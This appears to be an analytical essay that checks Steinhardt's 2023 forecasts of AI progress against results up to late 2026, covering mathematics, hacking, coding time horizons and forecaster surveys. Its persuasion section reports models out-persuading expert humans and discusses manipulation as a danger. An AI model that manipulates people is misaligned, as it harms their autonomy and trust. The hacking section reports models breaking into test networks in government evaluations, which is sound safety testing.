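Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reviewed his forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems. The best score had risen by 18 percentage points in about a year, to 69.6 per cent. OpenAI researchers had reached it by having GPT-4 write solutions to training problems, keeping those with the correct final answer, and training the model on them. They only wanted to teach it a consistent format, but Steinhardt guessed that this step had added about 8 of the 18 points, more than any other cause. He had predicted gains from better chains of thought, but admitted that he was probably thinking of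 improvements in how people used models, not in how developers trained them.

### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

| Forecast in June 2023 | Expected by | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| 92% on MATH (Metaculus) | 2025 | 94.8% in September 2024 |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Metaculus median) | 2028 | July 2025 |
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | 2030 | No direct comparison, but near-perfect scores on very hard problems in 2026 |
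| Superhuman hacking | 2030 | Most expert-level exercises solved in 2026 |
| Superhuman coding | 2030 | Half of tasks that take a person about two working days, in 2026 |
| Several human-equivalent days of work without a reset | 2030 | Similar to coding, but with low reliability |

The MATH forecast was only slightly too cautious. OpenAI reported the 94.8 per cent when it announced o1, and by then the best score had been rising quickly for two years. People who extrapolated that rise had done much better than those who relied on their sense of what was plausible. In 2022, a group of experienced general forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that the best score would pass 55 per cent by mid-2024. They hadn't taken account of Minerva, which had just raised the best score from 7 to 50 per cent.

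The Olympiad forecast was wrong by three years. In 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes an OpenAI researcher, a former doctoral student of Steinhardt's, who had predicted in 2021 that the best model would score 30 per cent on MATH by July 2025 and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

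Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence of new progress, because five of the six problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. This makes the forecast look worse, because it means models were already close to the required level before the contest.

The Olympiad also asks for proofs in ordinary language, which a program can't easily check. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof. Evidently, either the skill had spread beyond problems with a single answer to match, or developers had found ways to train on problems without one.

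Models soon began solving harder problems with checkable answers. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems between them, but the corrections can't plausibly account for most of such a large rise.

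Steinhardt had proposed a stricter test for 2030, in which GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty of a Californian university would try to prove the same five random theorems from a combinatorics journal. He gave a 50 per cent chance that the model would prove more of them than the median professor, and do so faster. FrontierMath doesn't settle this, because its problems require an answer that a program can check rather than a proof.

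### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid improvement in every field tested. In one kind of exercise, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so a program can mark the result immediately. Before April 2025, no model could do any of AISI's expert-level exercises. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a year later, succeeded at these 73 per cent of the time. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at the harder exercises, 20 times the limit for the easier ones.

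AISI also built two simulated company networks to test whether models could carry out a long attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and the second, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The networks were also small and undefended, and the model already had access when it started. AISI describes the tests as measuring planning and persistence, so they don't show that the model could get past a company's security staff.

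Evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Stewart reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Part of the spike may come from partners clearing a backlog, because Anthropic had given them early access to find and fix flaws. Steinhardt had predicted that models would search large bodies of code for flaws more thoroughly than people could, which is probably his most accurate prediction about a specific use.

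### Coding and autonomy

For software, the most useful measure is METR's 50 per cent time horizon. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* illustrates how hard it has been to forecast. Its author, who works at METR, made forecasts at the start of 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the author already found them much too conservative. By April, the best measured horizon was roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia.

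These figures are rough. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

Sixteen hours is two working days, which is close to the several days that Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to manage without a reset. How close depends on how often the model may fail. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a logistic curve, which can be written as:

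chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is the length of the task, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, would finish about 92 per cent of one-hour tasks and 41 per cent of tasks that take three working days. It would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about five minutes or less. That last figure requires extrapolating the curve a long way, but it shows why a model with a two-day horizon can't be relied on to work unsupervised for two days.

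METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the models to a new employee or a contractor with little background knowledge. Someone who knows a project well can work faster, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day of an experienced employee's work. Steinhardt's forecast of superhuman coding therefore looks accurate for well-specified programs with tests, but nobody has shown that it holds for a software engineer's whole job.

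### Did forecasts improve once reasoning models existed?

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025 in a survey by AI Digest. They already knew about o1, and OpenAI showed its early o3 results around the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
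|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts for mathematics and machine learning were almost exactly right, even though scores on FrontierMath rose 20-fold. Forecasters did worst on hacking, one of the skills Steinhardt had singled out. Some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract attention.

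Half the forecasters in the survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this later predicted the benchmark results just as accurately, so optimism among the forecasters doesn't explain the survey's good results.

Software repair was the only benchmark where the median forecast was too high, and faulty tests in the benchmark may explain why. Epoch AI doubted this, because earlier analyses had found that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were flawed. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score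 about 84 per cent, so the best model was probably much closer to the real limit than its score suggests.

### Work that is slow or difficult to check

If automatic checks drive progress, progress should be slower where checking is slow, expensive or dependent on disputed judgements. The evidence mostly supports this.

Computer use is a mixed case. In March 2025 the time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for mathematics and software, but METR found that they were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The OSWorld paper had traced 75 per cent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. By the end of the year the best model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld, about the same as the human score of 72.4 per cent. OSWorld's tasks are short, and a program can check the computer afterwards to see whether the model succeeded.

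Longer computer tasks have more ways to go wrong, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished only about a fifth of those in OSWorld 2.0. A program can still check this work, so a task isn't easy just because it can be checked. The model also has to do every part reliably, which was the other half of Steinhardt's condition.

In biology, what a model can write is different from what a person can do with it. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expert training.

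*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the one randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work, found much less. In the trial, 153 people attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of the first group (roughly four people) completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the second (roughly five). These numbers are far too small to rule out a useful benefit, and the models are more than a year old. Still, the result fits Steinhardt's condition about data, because a model can practise answering biology questions millions of times, but cells take days to grow and a novice has to learn to handle them.

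Self-driving cars improved more slowly than anything else METR compared. Tesla's system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, a factor of 1.5, while time horizons on a practice version of the AIME doubled about every three months, or 16-fold a year. The comparison is loose because Tesla doesn't train its cars the way developers train language models. Driving success is easy to measure by counting the miles between failures, but collecting those miles is slow and a failure can kill someone. Steinhardt had expected physical skills to lag for a similar reason. He gave only a 40 per cent chance that a general model in 2030 could assemble a detailed model Ferrari by itself.

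Measured progress in open-ended research can depend heavily on the choice of task. In 2025, a model scored 1.13 on only five of the seven problems in RE-Bench, where 1 is the level set by human experts. Each problem gives the model a number to improve, such as the speed of a program. Epoch AI points out that real research has fewer clear signals, larger codebases and more things happening at once.

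Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to that in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and judgements of research differ, but the outcome closely matches the division of labour Steinhardt had described, with models running the experiments and people judging their value.

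### Persuasion advanced without an obvious check

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that models out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuasion should have been one of the slower skills to advance, because no program can check whether an argument will change someone's mind.

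There are several possible reasons. Pretraining exposes models to an enormous number of arguments, and they can produce relevant facts faster than a human debater can. Developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, which may reward convincing writing even when nobody intends it. Researchers can also measure persuasion by counting donations or asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation, but each measurement needs a person, so it costs far more than running a software test.

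Steinhardt listed manipulation as one of the main dangers of GPT2030. He compared the model to a con artist who has practised on hundreds of people, and calculated that a model with a million simultaneous users would gain 114 years of conversation every hour. He picked out the skill, but he expected it to come from learning from users at a huge scale, which models may not have needed. OpenAI rated the risk from persuasion as medium when the 2025 survey began. The forecasters gave a 40 per cent chance that the rating would rise to high, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the question.

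### Did reasoning models cause the acceleration?

Progress has sped up on broad measures as well as in particular fields. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 8.3 points a year up to 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI rounds this increase to 90 per cent. The ratio between the two rates has a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 3.1.

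The date makes it harder to credit reasoning models with the acceleration, because OpenAI did not announce o1 until September 2024. The whole interval for the date, from March 2023 to August 2024, falls before that announcement. Epoch AI also applied the same method to METR's time horizons and found a smaller acceleration of 40 per cent in October 2024, just after o1.

The method itself may explain the early date. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet, so the fit couldn't include a sudden jump. Suppose progress really jumped when o1 appeared and then continued at the faster rate. The second line, extended backwards, would meet the first some time before the jump:

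time before the jump = size of the jump / (new rate − old rate)

The rates differ by about 7.1 points a year, so a jump of only 3 points would move the bend from September back to April. The best score rose by 4.1 points between Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 and o1-mini in September, although the old trend would have produced some of that rise. In Epoch AI's later study, the separate trend for reasoning models includes a jump. On the measures that had accelerated, this trend was the best of eight kinds of curve at predicting later results. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the choice of curve isn't certain.

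There is some sign of faster progress before o1, though. The best score rose 1.5 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version, then 5 points in under seven weeks to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wasn't a reasoning model. Gemini's score is uncertain enough that much of this rise could be an error. The slow year before it also reflects GPT-4's large lead. Stewart notes that no later model has led the index for as long, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from other companies catching up and then competing more closely.

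METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows a sharper change. By its figures, time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest.

Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. When METR added, removed and corrected tasks for this version, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March 2026 it corrected its modelling, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The acceleration is probably still real, because the earlier version also showed one, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

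Better agent software is another possible cause, since a model can do more with good tools and instructions. METR ran five models on the same tasks with two sets of evaluation software, which provides a small test of this. Switching software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. At a doubling time of 89 days, the larger effect equals about five weeks of progress. Switching between two competent systems therefore can't explain an acceleration that has lasted for years, though the gap between crude early software and current software may be larger.

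Developers also spent much more on computing power. Most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training computation, so the extra money could have helped mainly through experiments, training data and reinforcement learning. That makes the effect of spending hard to separate from the effect of reasoning models, because companies had more reason to build large collections of checkable problems once they had a training method that could use them.

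The measures may exaggerate how general the acceleration is. Epoch AI warns that the three that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their efforts and programs can check answers. METR argues that benchmark researchers in general prefer tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are also easy for developers to train models on, and that researchers may choose fields where they expect models to improve soon. The benchmarks METR compared hardly test the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

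Reasoning models probably caused much of the acceleration in mathematics and software, adding to improvements that had already begun. Outside those fields, there is too little data from before 2024 to tell whether progress sped up.

Reasoning models might not keep up this pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new figures, argues, as Ord does, that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. But AI's help with development may be replacing reinforcement learning as a source of speed. According to Globaia's summary, an assessment METR published on 5 November 2026 estimates that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. The estimate relies partly on unreleased models and on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement much more than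 would be ideal.
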